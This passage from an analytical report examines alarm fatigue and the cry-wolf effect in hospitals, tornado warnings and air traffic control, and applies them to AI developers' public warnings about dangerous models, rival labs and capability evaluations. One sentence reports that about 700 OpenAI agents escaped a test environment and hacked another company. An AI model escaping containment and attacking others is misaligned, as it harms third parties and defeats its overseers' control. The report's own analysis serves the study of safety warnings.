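| Needless alarms in the previous two hours | Intensive care: minutes until half were answered | Intensive care: minutes until 90% were answered | Ward: minutes until half were answered | Ward: minutes until 90% were answered |
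|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 | 18.6 | 9.8 | 25.0 |
| 30–79 | 6.3 | 22.5 | 11.6 | 44.6 |
| 80 or more | 16.0 | 32.0 | 8.3 | 63.8 |

In intensive care, the typical response took ten times as long after the largest number of needless alarms. On the ward, the typical response changed little, but the slowest responses became much slower. This is consistent with alarm fatigue, but a nurse may also be slow because other patients need attention, and the study was too small to adjust for workload or for how ill each child was. The top row for intensive care is based on 70 alarms and the bottom row on only 27.

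By contrast, a later study led by Bonafide found that the number of needless alarms in the previous two hours had no effect on response time, according to Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017). Nurses took 1.2 minutes to answer an alarm for a lethal heart rhythm and 10.4 minutes to answer others. They were also about twice as fast if the same child had already had an alarm that needed action. According to the hospital's own summary, from CHOP (the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia), nurses took about seven minutes on average to answer an alarm, but less than one minute when it called for action.

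Slow responses may therefore reflect good judgment as well as fatigue. Researchers who followed nurses on a general children's unit found that they did not respond to 67% of the alarms. Healio's *Nurse response rate to monitor alarms low in hospital pediatric units* (2019) reports that the nurses often found no need to do anything more. If nurses can usually tell which alarms matter, ignoring most of the rest does little harm, but they could still miss a rare serious alarm that looks like all the others.

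Most researchers who study alarm fatigue ask nurses how they feel instead of timing their responses. Michels, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, reviewed 32 publications and found no agreed definition of the term. They counted 16 uses of questionnaires and six of direct observation, either of alarms or of people's responses. They also note that too many true alarms can cause fatigue, so a questionnaire score doesn't show that false alarms caused it.

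*The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* (Bråberg, Vesterlund and colleagues, 2026), the newest review, covers 13 articles. It included articles regardless of their quality. In one of the articles, 93% of nurses said that alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms. In another, 75% said the alarms made them more physically exhausted. *Exploring ICU nurses' response to alarm management* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also concludes that frequent alarms erode nurses' trust, but from research based on nurses' own accounts. Such accounts are good evidence that the alarms make the work miserable, but weaker evidence of how often a nurse misses a real emergency because of them. *Alarm Fatigue and Missed Nursing Care*, a 2026 survey of children's intensive care nurses, found only a weak correlation between fatigue scores and the reasons nurses gave for missing care.

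Some patients have nevertheless died after staff turned an alarm off or failed to respond. Bråberg and colleagues describe a case in which staff turned the alarms off after an operation and did not turn them back on. Nobody noticed the patient struggling to breathe, and the patient died. The average response time can be good even when a few cases like this occur.

### Tornado warnings

About 75% of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms. People are supposed to take shelter each time, usually with no way to confirm the danger until it is very close.

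*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) found signs of a cry-wolf effect. It compared tornadoes that struck between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different shares of false warnings, adjusting for other factors that affect casualties. Where the share of false warnings was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths from a tornado were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries were 14% to 32% higher. The study measured actual casualties rather than survey responses, but it did not observe whether anyone ignored a warning, and areas with many false warnings may differ in ways that the adjustments missed.

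Surveys give little support to the idea that people stop responding after repeated false alarms. For *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), Lim, Liu and Egnoto asked residents of the southeastern United States about tornado warnings and compared the answers with local records. People overestimated the warnings' accuracy, and their estimates of the share of false alarms did not correlate with the true share in their county. Neither the true share nor the number of warnings predicted whether people said they took shelter. People who believed that more of the warnings were false were actually more likely to say they took shelter.

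*Cry Wolf Effect?* had 4,162 responses across four surveys, according to its official record, which was a large enough sample that a strong effect should have shown up. However, people may say that they take shelter when they don't, and the residents most likely to ignore warnings may also be less likely to answer surveys. Casualties could rise because a small minority stops responding, which would hardly change the average. False warnings and deaths may also both be more common where storms are harder to forecast. Together, the two studies leave the size of the effect very uncertain.

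Experiments avoid some of these problems because researchers control how many alarms are false. In a 2015 study by the psychologists Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, people decided over many simulated nights whether to pay to salt a town's roads or risk a large penalty if the roads froze. A computer advised them, and the share of its warnings that were false varied between groups. Very high and very low rates of false alarms both led to worse decisions, but slightly lowering the rate made no significant difference to whether people followed the advice. When people were told the probability of freezing, they followed the advice more often and made better decisions.

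US forecasters have since moved toward fewer warnings. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reported in 2017 that they were using a higher threshold for warnings without a gain in forecasting skill, so they were missing more tornadoes and giving people less time. Simmons saw merit in reducing false alarms, but Simmons and Sutter's estimates suggest that the change might not save lives overall, because the harm from extra false warnings was about equal to the benefit of more lead time.

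### Air traffic control

The clearest field evidence against a cry-wolf effect comes from air traffic controllers, whose computers sound a conflict alert when two aircraft seem likely to come too close together. Investigators had partly blamed the effect for some collisions, so Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, expected to find it. They examined radar tracks and controllers' actions around 495 alerts, of which 45% were false, though the share varied from 28% to 58%.

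Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but showed no sign of ignoring true ones or responding later. Many had changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded. A companion paper, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), also found no link between a centre's share of false alerts and how often aircraft came too close.

A controller who doesn't respond to an alert has not necessarily ignored it. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* found that controllers made no response to most of the alerts it examined, many of which were very brief. By the time an alert sounds, a controller may have seen the problem on the radar screen and dealt with it, or seen that there is no problem. Wickens and colleagues found lower compliance when a conflict was harder to visualise, which suggests that controllers'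 own view of the traffic helps keep false alerts from doing harm.

The controllers' alerts were also much more reliable than hospital monitor alarms. Even where false alerts were most common, about 42% of alerts were true. In a 1995 laboratory experiment by Getty and colleagues, which Manzey and colleagues describe, people responded quickly when at least 39% of alarms were true but much more slowly when only 25% were. By that standard, the controllers' alerts were reliable enough to get a fast response, but tornado warnings, at about 25% true, were not. The cut-off must depend on the stakes and the effort involved, so this comparison is only suggestive. Still, the air traffic result doesn't show that people would keep responding to alarms that are nearly always false.

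### What makes people stop responding

The number of alarms affects how people respond, regardless of how many are false, but the effect is smaller for serious alarms than for minor ones. Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, collected 396,011 alarms from three Swedish emergency departments over two months. Staff typically took 11 seconds to confirm a severe alarm on the monitor and 132 seconds to confirm a less severe one. They estimate that another 100 alarms in an hour would add less than one second for severe alarms and about 21 seconds for less severe ones. The researchers couldn't tell which alarms were false, so these estimates reflect only the effect of volume. Confirming an alarm also doesn't prove that anyone examined the patient.

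Workload has a stronger effect. In the last of the chemical plant experiments, 60 students had a third task. The 12 whose alarms were only 10% true now ignored most of them, even though they could still check, and three of these students ignored more than 90%. When 30% of the alarms were true, most students kept checking. In the later study led by Bonafide, nurses with one patient answered alarms in 3.5 minutes, while those with more than two patients took 10.6 minutes. Workload may also explain some of what looks like fatigue from false alarms, since investigating a false alarm is extra work.

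The effort of checking had surprisingly little effect on whether people responded to alarms in the laboratory. In the third experiment by Manzey and colleagues, a full check took about 14 seconds instead of eight, and only three of 60 students ignored more than 80% of the alarms. But both checks were short and always gave the right answer. Someone who has to spend a day on each check, or who still has doubts afterward, might stop checking much sooner.

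People respond better if they can see why the alarm sounded. In the study that linked needless alarms to slow responses, monitors texted the nurse's phone with only the room number and the word "monitor". A nurse elsewhere couldn't tell whether a sensor had come loose or a child had stopped breathing. One remedy is a graded alarm, which gives different signals for possible and probable danger. Manzey and colleagues cite experiments in which graded alarms significantly improved decisions when people had no other information. Wickens and Colcombe thought the benefits needed more research.

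But more explanation is not always better. *Increasing transparency of computer-aided detection impairs decision-making in visual search* tested computer aids that help people look for targets in images. People raised more false alarms of their own with a more transparent version of an aid when it was right only 33% or 66% of the time, but not when it was right 83% of the time. An explanation from an unreliable system may make a wrong answer more persuasive. The students at the simulated plant had separate evidence about whether the alarm was true, which was more useful.

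An independent source of information seems to be the best protection against the cry-wolf effect. Controllers have their radar screens, and the officers who dealt with the false nuclear alert of November 1979 had raw satellite data and radar stations. This lets people dismiss a false alarm quickly without learning to dismiss every alarm. But it helps only if they have time to use it, which the overloaded students lacked.

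### Rare warnings of grave danger

Most of these findings concern alarms that sound many times an hour, so they apply best to AI systems that raise alarms about individual messages or actions, such as the monitor that pages OpenAI's staff about possible security breaches. If such a monitor paged people several times a night, the research on workload and checking would apply directly.

A public warning that a new model may have a dangerous ability is more like a tornado warning. It comes rarely, concerns a grave danger and reaches people who usually can't check it. Three warnings a year won't wear anyone out, so any harm from false alarms would have to come from making the source less credible. People also can't learn the share of true alarms from a handful of cases, especially when nobody can establish which ones were true. The tornado surveys suggest that even people who receive many warnings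 can misjudge how often they are false.

False alarms can lead people to disable a warning system even when their lives depend on it. *A Framework for Selecting and Assessing Wearable Sensors* describes a trawler off the coast of Scotland whose crew switched off the flooding alarm because frequent false alarms about a rare danger kept waking them. Three fishermen drowned when the boat flooded in April 2016.

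Clear instructions can prevent this kind of discounting. Manzey and colleagues recommend giving operators who can't check an alarm binding orders to respond whenever a miss would be much worse than a false alarm. Airline pilots already have such orders for collision warnings. American bomber crews had orders too, and in June 1980 they responded promptly to a warning only seven months after a false one. Orders work inside an airline, an air force or an AI company, but a developer that warns the public or a foreign government can't order them to respond.

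## How do past false alarms change the value of the next AI warning?

A warning prevents harm only if somebody acts on it. If people pay less attention to a source that has often been wrong, a false alarm does further harm by making later warnings less useful.

### Tuning the alarm for its listeners

Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, studied cockpits, power plant control rooms and automated factories, where a machine raises alarms and a person checks them. Designers usually set the alarm threshold to give the machine alone the best balance of hits and false alarms. Sorkin and Woods modelled the machine and the person as two imperfect detectors whose errors partly overlap, and showed that this threshold is not the best one for the pair. The pair's performance depends heavily on how the person handles alarms, so designers can improve it a lot by accounting for the person's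 workload.

In the earlier worked example, 2% of models are dangerous, a miss is 500 times as bad as a needless alarm, and the test has a d′ of 3. The best threshold sets off about 2,490 alarms per 10,000 models, 198 of them true. Suppose the developer's reviewers have time to investigate only 300 alarms. If they choose at random, they will reach about 24 of the 200 dangerous models. With a stricter threshold that sets off only 300 alarms, they will reach 158. They could also reach 158 with the original threshold if each alarm came with its test score, because they could investigate the highest scores first.

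Now suppose that listeners have time to respond to every alarm but don't trust them all. They match their response rate to the share of alarms that are true, as most of Bliss's students did. At the original threshold, only 8% of alarms are true, so listeners respond to 8% of them, and about 16 of the 200 dangerous models get safeguards. The total loss from errors is then about 92,300 units, only slightly better than the 100,000 from never sounding the alarm.

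To find the best threshold for these listeners, multiply the response rate by the net benefit of responding:

response rate × (dangerous models caught × 500 − safe models flagged)

The result is largest at a cut-off of 2.63 standard deviations above the average safe model, compared with 0.73 before. The test now catches 64% of dangerous models, and about one alarm in four is false. A model that scores exactly at the cut-off has a 38% chance of being dangerous, compared with 0.2% before. If the two errors were equally bad and everyone responded, the best cut-off would be 2.80, so the bias toward false alarms has almost disappeared.

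This assumption is extreme because it means listeners ignore how bad a miss would be. Some people have orders to respond to every alarm, and others can check an alarm before dismissing it. The table shows what happens if only some listeners match their response rate to the share of alarms that are true, while the rest always act.

| Listeners who always respond | Dangerous models caught | Safe models flagged | Share of true alarms | Dangerous models that get safeguards (of 200) | Cost of errors per 10,000 models |
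|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 99% | 23% | 8% | 198 | 3,440 |
| Nine in ten | 98% | 20% | 9% | 179 | 12,300 |
| Half | 79% | 1.5% | 53% | 121 | 39,600 |
| None | 64% | 0.4% | 75% | 97 | 51,400 |

If one listener in ten discounts alarms, errors do more than three times as much harm, but the best threshold barely changes because the developer would have to miss too many real dangers to regain the trust of a small group. If half of the listeners discount alarms, a much stricter threshold is worthwhile.

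Discounting also makes a better test far more valuable. Raising d′ from 3 to 4 reduces the loss by about 2,200 units when everyone responds, but by about 29,600 when everyone matches, because the better test can catch 86% of dangerous models with 91% of its alarms true. With a d′ of 1, no threshold brings the loss below about 97,000, so adjusting the threshold barely helps a developer with a poor test and distrustful listeners.

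Weather forecasters face the same problem. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, Roulston and Smith (2004) estimate that losing sheep to a wolf would cost Aesop's villagers ten times as much as answering the shepherd boy's call. By the usual rule, he should therefore call once the chance of a wolf reaches 10%. In their model, the share of people who respond is the warning threshold probability raised to a power λ, which measures how intolerant people are of false alarms. If λ is zero, everyone always responds.

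Suppose protection costs 1% of the possible loss, and forecasts of every probability are equally common. If everyone acts on every warning, forecasters should warn once the chance of the event reaches 1%. With a λ of 0.2, they should wait until the chance is about 30%, which cuts the expected cost by more than half. With a λ of 1 and very cheap protection, the best threshold is about 58%, close to the 60% that the UK Met Office used for early warnings of severe weather.

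Roulston and Smith find the adjustment most useful when people are moderately intolerant of false alarms. If people are very intolerant and confident forecasts are rare, it saves less than 5%, because people then respond only to near-certain warnings, which forecasters can seldom give. AI may well fit this second case. They add that the true relation between thresholds and compliance is poorly understood and may depend on what people's neighbours do.

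They would rather have forecasters publish the probability and let each user choose a threshold. *Credible Forecast Guidance in a Cost-Loss Game* (Bolton and Katok, 2018) reviews earlier studies that found, as the road-salting experiment did, that seeing probabilities can improve people's decisions, though those decisions still fall short of the best possible ones.

### What one false alarm does to the next warning

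A developer can count lost trust as part of the harm from a false alarm. Suppose each false alarm makes people one percentage point less likely to respond to the next real danger. In the worked example, where missing a danger does 500 units of harm, this adds 0.01 × 500 = 5 units to the 1 unit of harm from a false alarm. The probability of danger that justifies action rises from 0.2% to 1.2%, and the best threshold now catches 95% of dangerous models and flags 9% of safe ones. Missing a danger can damage trust too, but adding 5 units to 500 changes very little. Lost trust therefore matters most when the response does little harm, which is also when the smoke detector principle would otherwise favour many alarms.

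It is rational to discount a source's warnings somewhat after a false alarm, because the false alarm is evidence about the source. The calm and anxious experts from the discussion of evolved fear both warn about 90% of dangerous models, but the calm one also warns about 9% of safe models and the anxious one about 45%. If 1% of models are dangerous, and a listener thinks the expert is equally likely to be either type, a first warning should raise the probability of danger to about 3.3%. If that warning turns out to be false, the chance that the expert is the anxious type rises from one half to five sixths. The next warning should then raise the probability of danger to only 2.3%.

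More false alarms can't push the chance that a warning is right below about 2%, the value for a warning known to come from the anxious expert. If responding takes little money or effort, a 2% chance may be enough to justify it. The expert can also regain trust by correctly staying silent, but making up for one false alarm takes slightly more than three such silences, and the public rarely notices them.

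The 2% floor disappears if listeners suspect that the source would warn whatever the evidence. A warning from such a source carries no information.

Mackie (2023), in *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations*, a briefing note from University College London's Warning Research Centre, concludes that people who understand why a false alarm happened will usually respond as readily to the next warning. Mackie also cites evidence that when a hazard has many false alarms, warnings about it become less effective over time at prompting early action.

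### The accusation of crying wolf

People who accuse AI companies of crying wolf often begin with GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI withheld the full model because of concerns about malicious uses and published a much smaller version instead (*Better language models and their implications*, 2019). Over the following months, it released larger versions one at a time. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the process, explains that the gaps between releases gave the company time to analyse risks and benefits.

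OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November. By then it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, only some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, though it acknowledged that it couldn't be aware of every threat. The public had only had access to the smaller versions until then, so the lack of strong evidence could not have shown that the full model was safe.

Critics objected to how OpenAI delivered the warning as well as to its content. EFF, a digital rights group, thought the release strategy could have been much better, whether or not OpenAI was right to withhold the model. It also worried about warnings that hint at dangers without backing them up. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, applauded the gradual release but questioned the fanfare, according to MIT Technology Review. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, said the field would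 need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research and had to start making them.

The GPT-2 warning was probably a false alarm about large-scale misuse of that model. But OpenAI had warned about harms such as spam and disinformation, and its precaution was a nine-month delay. People who cite GPT-2 as a failed prediction of the end of the world are misdescribing the warning.

The accusation returned in September 2026. ABC7's *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026) reports that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI warned of grave danger within days of one another. A safety researcher had just resigned in protest, and investigators had reported that about 700 OpenAI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. Among outside experts, Peter Slattery of MIT found it somewhat plausible that AI could improve itself beyond human control. Sauvik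 Das of Carnegie Mellon had not seen a convincing account of how that could happen, but thought AI could make it much easier for a malicious person to build a biological weapon.

Critics saw a commercial motive in AI companies' warnings. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, thought stories of rogue AI impress investors, and Serazio (2026) made a similar point in Fortune, in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) added that talk of extinction distracts people from the damage AI is already doing. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) observed that the companies had spent years warning about their technology while their business grew enormously.

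In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) replies that several of the executives gave the same warnings before they had AI companies, and that people with nothing to sell are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics, more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. Alexander also thinks scaring the public would be a foolish way to sell a product.

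This is a good answer to the claim that the warnings are insincere. It is weaker evidence that they are accurate, because hundreds of researchers who have read the same arguments can share the same mistake. The critics' point about motive still matters, because a company that gains from warning even when a model is harmless probably has a higher false-alarm rate. Its warnings should count for less than the same warnings from someone with no stake.

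*Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026), an article for the campaign group Pull the Plug, makes the accusation most directly. Jones lists warnings of job losses, loss of control and extinction alongside failed promises such as Bill Gates's 2004 forecast that spam would be gone in two years, and concludes that the public no longer knows what to believe. Jones still considers AI-built bioweapons and attacks on critical infrastructure serious risks, and worries that exaggeration makes people take them less seriously.

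That last worry is plausible, but Jones cites no survey showing that trust has fallen. In the one poll in the article, 89% of the public supported regulating AI. That hardly suggests people have stopped listening, though the poll didn't measure how they respond to warnings. A proper test would compare reactions to a new warning between people who have just read about earlier warnings that came to nothing and people who haven't. Until such a test is done, the size of any cry-wolf effect in public warnings about AI is a guess, and the tornado studies show that the guess could be badly wrong.

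### When no disaster follows a warning

A forecast fails when the predicted event doesn't happen by the predicted date. Clear failures are hard to find among prominent warnings of AI catastrophe. Three of the best-known warnings of 2023 were an open letter calling for a six-month pause, a one-sentence statement on extinction risk from the Center for AI Safety, and an article by Eliezer Yudkowsky in Time. None of them gave a date for a disaster or said that the models available then would cause one. Geoffrey Hinton predicted that year that AI would become smarter than people within five to 20 years, and his forecast can't fail until 2043.

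An informal appeal on Twitter for specific predictions that had proved wrong also produced none that clearly qualified. Fewer than 10,000 people saw it, many of them already worried about AI, so it is only weak evidence that there are none. The appeal did turn up some overcautious proposals to regulate AI. A 2023 report by The Future Society, a non-profit organisation, included models trained with as few as 10²³ computing operations in a class that could pose an existential risk if seriously misaligned. Meta had already released a model above that level, without disaster. People who mistakenly remember such a proposal as a forecast may well trust the next proposal less.

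Critics fairly object to warnings that never name a date. Yudkowsky has repeatedly declined to say when catastrophe would come. This may be honest, since nobody knows how fast AI will improve, but it also means that his warning can't be proved wrong, however many years pass without a catastrophe.

A warning about a small probability is different, because the danger usually won't appear even if the warning is correct. In *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, the villagers run out, find no wolf and call the boy an alarmist. He protests that he only gave the odds. If his 5% figure is right, he has a 36% chance of calling 20 times without a wolf appearing. After 60 calls without a wolf, the villagers would have good reason to doubt him, because the chance of that would be below 5% if his figure were right.

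Nobody will get 60 independent tests of a warning about human extinction. Jones reports that Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, put the chance that AI kills everyone within about ten years at 10%. If AI hasn't killed everyone by 2036, that will count only slightly against the estimate, and if it has, nobody will be left to credit the estimate. People who make such warnings can earn trust only through smaller claims that others can check sooner, such as predictions of what the next models will be able to do.

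A predicted disaster may fail to happen because people heeded the warning. Many older computer programs stored the year as two digits, so programmers feared the software would mistake 2000 for 1900 and bring down banks, power grids and hospitals. Programmers worked on the problem for more than a decade, and governments spent billions of dollars on it. The United Nations set up a centre to track each country's readiness, and the United States and Russia cooperated to prevent a computer error from setting off a nuclear launch. When 1 January 2000 passed quietly, many people decided the "Y2K" problem had been a fuss over nothing.

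The Y2K bug was real, so the warning was not a false alarm. It is harder to say how much of the spending was necessary, because that would require comparing organisations that prepared thoroughly with similar ones that didn't. Y2K also had a known cause, a fixed deadline and an agreed repair, and governments were fairly confident beforehand that the repairs had worked. Someone who credits safeguards with preventing an AI disaster will usually have much less evidence that there was a disaster to prevent.

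### Checking the warning about Claude Mythos Preview

A claim about what a model can do is easier to check than a claim about the harm it will cause. In April 2026 Anthropic said that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was far better than earlier models at finding and exploiting software weaknesses. The company gave access only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair important software first.

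In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quotes an early reaction that the announcement seemed overhyped, partly because outsiders couldn't evaluate the model themselves. Other sceptics pointed out that OpenAI had released GPT-5.5, which did about as well as Mythos on many tests, without a catastrophe. Critics accused the podcaster Rob Wiblin of alarmism for a video about Mythos, but in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* he was evenly split on that question.

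The British government's AI Security Institute did get access, and its report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, describes the model as an improvement on its predecessors, with the clearest gains on multi-step simulated attacks. In June, for *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI gathered all the public evidence it could find and assessed Anthropic's two claims separately.

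The claim about exploiting weaknesses held up. Epoch combined about 15 tests into an index and found Mythos Preview seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. In one simulated attack, Mythos Preview completed every step in three of ten attempts, which no other model had ever done. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had looked equal because some testers had used an earlier, weaker version of Mythos, and because several of the tests were too easy for both models to show a difference.

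The evidence on Mythos's ability to find weaknesses was mixed. Among 21 large organisations, newly recorded serious vulnerabilities were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But part of the rise may reflect more searching, because Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million of free use. In curl, a widely used program that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos reported one minor vulnerability and four false positives. Curl's lead developer saw no sign that Mythos was better at finding weaknesses than earlier tools. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at this, and that the main advantages of Mythos may be fewer false positives and a better sense of which weaknesses matter.

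So Anthropic's warning was right about one ability and unproven about the other. On this evidence, a listener should take the company's next claim about hacking seriously while waiting for details of what has improved. Reaching even this verdict took two months and several new tests, so the people who called the warning a false alarm in April and those who accepted all of it both decided too early.

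### When the listener is a competitor

Rival developers also have their own reasons to ignore these warnings or react badly to them. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which coming second is worth almost nothing. Competitors who learn that AI is more dangerous than they thought have little reason to slow down, because whoever stops still loses the race and remains exposed to the other's mistakes. Under some beliefs about each side's prospects, a limited AI disaster, or "warning shot", speeds the race up, although some people expect it to frighten companies and governments into cooperating. Such a disaster helps only if it leads to rules that change the rewards, such as liability for damage or an agreement to share the winnings.

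The result depends on the assumption that the winner takes nearly everything. If a runner-up could still do well, a warning might have more influence. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, has at least reasoned as the model predicts. Axios quotes him arguing that America cannot pause because China won't, and that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead.

*A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, describes two labs that each have a private warning system. Each lab decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show the other its evidence. A lab may disbelieve a warning it receives because the sender could be exaggerating to make it slow down. Because each lab is afraid of losing its place in the race, both can end up with risk thresholds so high that even compelling evidence doesn't lead them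 to act together.

A lab that discloses only its most alarming evidence can make matters worse, because its rival will learn to distrust whatever it shares. Warnings are most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify the evidence itself. The model has only two labs, and real labs may have other reasons to believe each other, such as staff who move between them. But the advice to share evidence in a form that rivals can check is sound even if real labs trust each other more than the labs in the model do.

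A warning can also cause trouble when it is believed. A lab that proves its model can do something dangerous also reveals that the model is very capable, and a rival may rush to catch up. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, works out when this would happen. In Ding's scenario, a lab tests its model and may find proof of a danger. It can publish the proof, which harms the lab somewhat, or stay silent. If it publishes, defenders take measures that make an accident less likely. After seeing the warning, the rival either keeps to its plans or speeds up, and speeding up makes an accident more likely.

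In Ding's numerical example, 70% of labs that find a danger are technically advanced, compared with 10% of the others. By speeding up, a rival gains 10 units if the first lab is advanced and nothing if it is not. Either way, it loses 3 units normally, or 6 once the danger is confirmed. Without any news, the rival expects a net loss of 1.4 units from speeding up, so it doesn't. If a randomly chosen lab confirmed a danger, the rival would speed up, because its expected gain of 7 units (70% of 10) would exceed the 6-unit loss.

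But advanced labs stay silent more often than other labs, because they have more to lose if a rival catches up. If the rival sped up after every warning, so many advanced labs would stay silent that most warnings would come from labs not worth chasing. So the rival speeds up only some of the time, just often enough that a lab that warns has a 60% chance of being advanced. At 60%, the rival does equally well on average whether it speeds up or holds back.

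The next table shows how the results change if someone outside the race, such as a government, rewards labs for warning. The changes in accident risk are relative to a world where no warning is possible. In this example, a public warning cuts the risk by three percentage points and a rival speeding up adds four, but the changes in the table are much smaller because most labs never issue a warning.

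| Outside reward for warning | Chance that the rival speeds up after a public warning | Change in accident risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | −0.020 |
| 1.725 units | 38% | −0.039 |
| 3.25 units | 61% | −0.024 |
| 6.25 units | 100% | +0.077 |
| 3.25 units, with a confidential channel as well | 8% | −0.159 |

Without a reward, voluntary warnings always reduce the risk in this model. The lab would suffer from an accident too, so it publishes a warning only if it expects the protection to outweigh the danger from a faster rival. A moderate reward leads to more warnings and reduces the risk further, but a large one causes so much racing that the warnings do more harm than good. If the critics are right that frightening announcements attract investors, their money is such a reward, and warnings are no longer guaranteed to reduce the risk.

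A confidential channel to defenders helps most, even though it reaches fewer of them in the example. Advanced labs can report a danger without alerting the rival, so more of them report. The rival still thinks a lab that warns publicly has a 60% chance of being advanced, but it speeds up after only 8% of public warnings.

Ding assumes that a lab can't fake a danger, so the model has no false alarms and no reputation to lose. It also has only one rival and one warning, and all its numbers are invented. If the first lab were too far ahead to catch, news of its progress would discourage the rival instead. There is little evidence yet on how often real labs behave as the model describes. OpenAI's chief executive called the Mythos announcement "fear-based marketing", and OpenAI soon expanded its own programme of restricted access to cybersecurity tools, but Ding notes that public records can't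 show whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule. In the clearest case of a lab reacting to a rival's progress, which involved no safety warning, OpenAI started work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

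## How well do capability evaluations tell dangerous models from safe ones?

A developer's warning can be no more reliable than the tests behind it. In the earlier example, a test with a d′ of 3 spared about three-quarters of safe models from needless safeguards, while a test with a d′ of 1 was hardly better than adding safeguards to every model. Nobody has measured d′ for a real test of biological-weapons ability, but recent studies show where test errors come from and how large some can be.

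### From a test score to real harm

Developers usually begin with cheap tests and move on to expensive ones if a model looks worrying. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that software can usually grade. Specialists may then probe the model by hand and judge how much it would help an attacker. An uplift trial gives some people the model and others only ordinary tools, and compares how well they do. No test can observe whether actual attackers would do more harm with the model, which is what the developer wants to know.

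Each step relies on an assumption that may be wrong. A benchmark score matters only if the questions measure a skill that attackers need, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that people often don't check this properly. Specialists have to guess which skills attackers lack. A model that fails a test of inventing new biological threats, for example, may still help an attacker in some other way. Participants in an uplift trial are not terrorists, and they work on harmless substitutes for the real task. Even if the trial accurately measures how much a model helps, an attacker also needs materials, money and secrecy.

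Kaur compares this with medicine, where researchers may measure a stand-in, such as blood pressure, because the outcome they care about takes years to appear. The stand-in is useful only if it predicts that outcome in the patients concerned. Benchmark scores also need evidence that they predict the outcome of interest, and a large study for Amazon suggests that they can mislead without it.

Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, had 527 non-experts write plans for fictional attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Some had an unreleased model and others had only internet search. Specialists then scored the plans without knowing who had used the model.

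| Type of weapon | Plans for which specialists rated the model's help as expert-level | Did the model make plans materially better? |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | No |
| Biological | 19% | No |
| Radiological | 68% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | No |

The study's cut-off for expert-level help was 10% of plans, so an alarm based on that measure alone would have sounded for all four types of weapon. An alarm based on the comparison with internet search would have sounded for only one. If danger means making people more capable than they already were, three of the first four alarms would have been false.

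However, the rule for material improvement was strict. It required a statistically significant gain of at least a tenth of the scale, both for people who wrote a plan from scratch with the model and for people who used it to revise an existing one. In chemistry, the model helped people revise the practical, non-scientific parts of their plans, but this did not satisfy the rule. A more lenient rule might have flagged chemistry too.

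### Two studies of biology novices

The most realistic test so far took place in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and worked on five tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a virus common in gene therapy.

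Researchers told the participants what to achieve but not how. Everyone could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the latest language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. The main question was how many people would complete all three core tasks: keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus.

Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). Dividing the first percentage by the second gives a risk ratio of 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with anything from a large drop in the success rate to a rise from 6.6% to about 17%.

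The other results looked better for the language models. People with access to them succeeded more often on four of the five tasks, most clearly in growing cells (69% compared with 55%), though that difference fell just short of statistical significance. The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that researchers tracked. Combining the tasks in one analysis, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people finished, so it is weaker evidence than a planned one.

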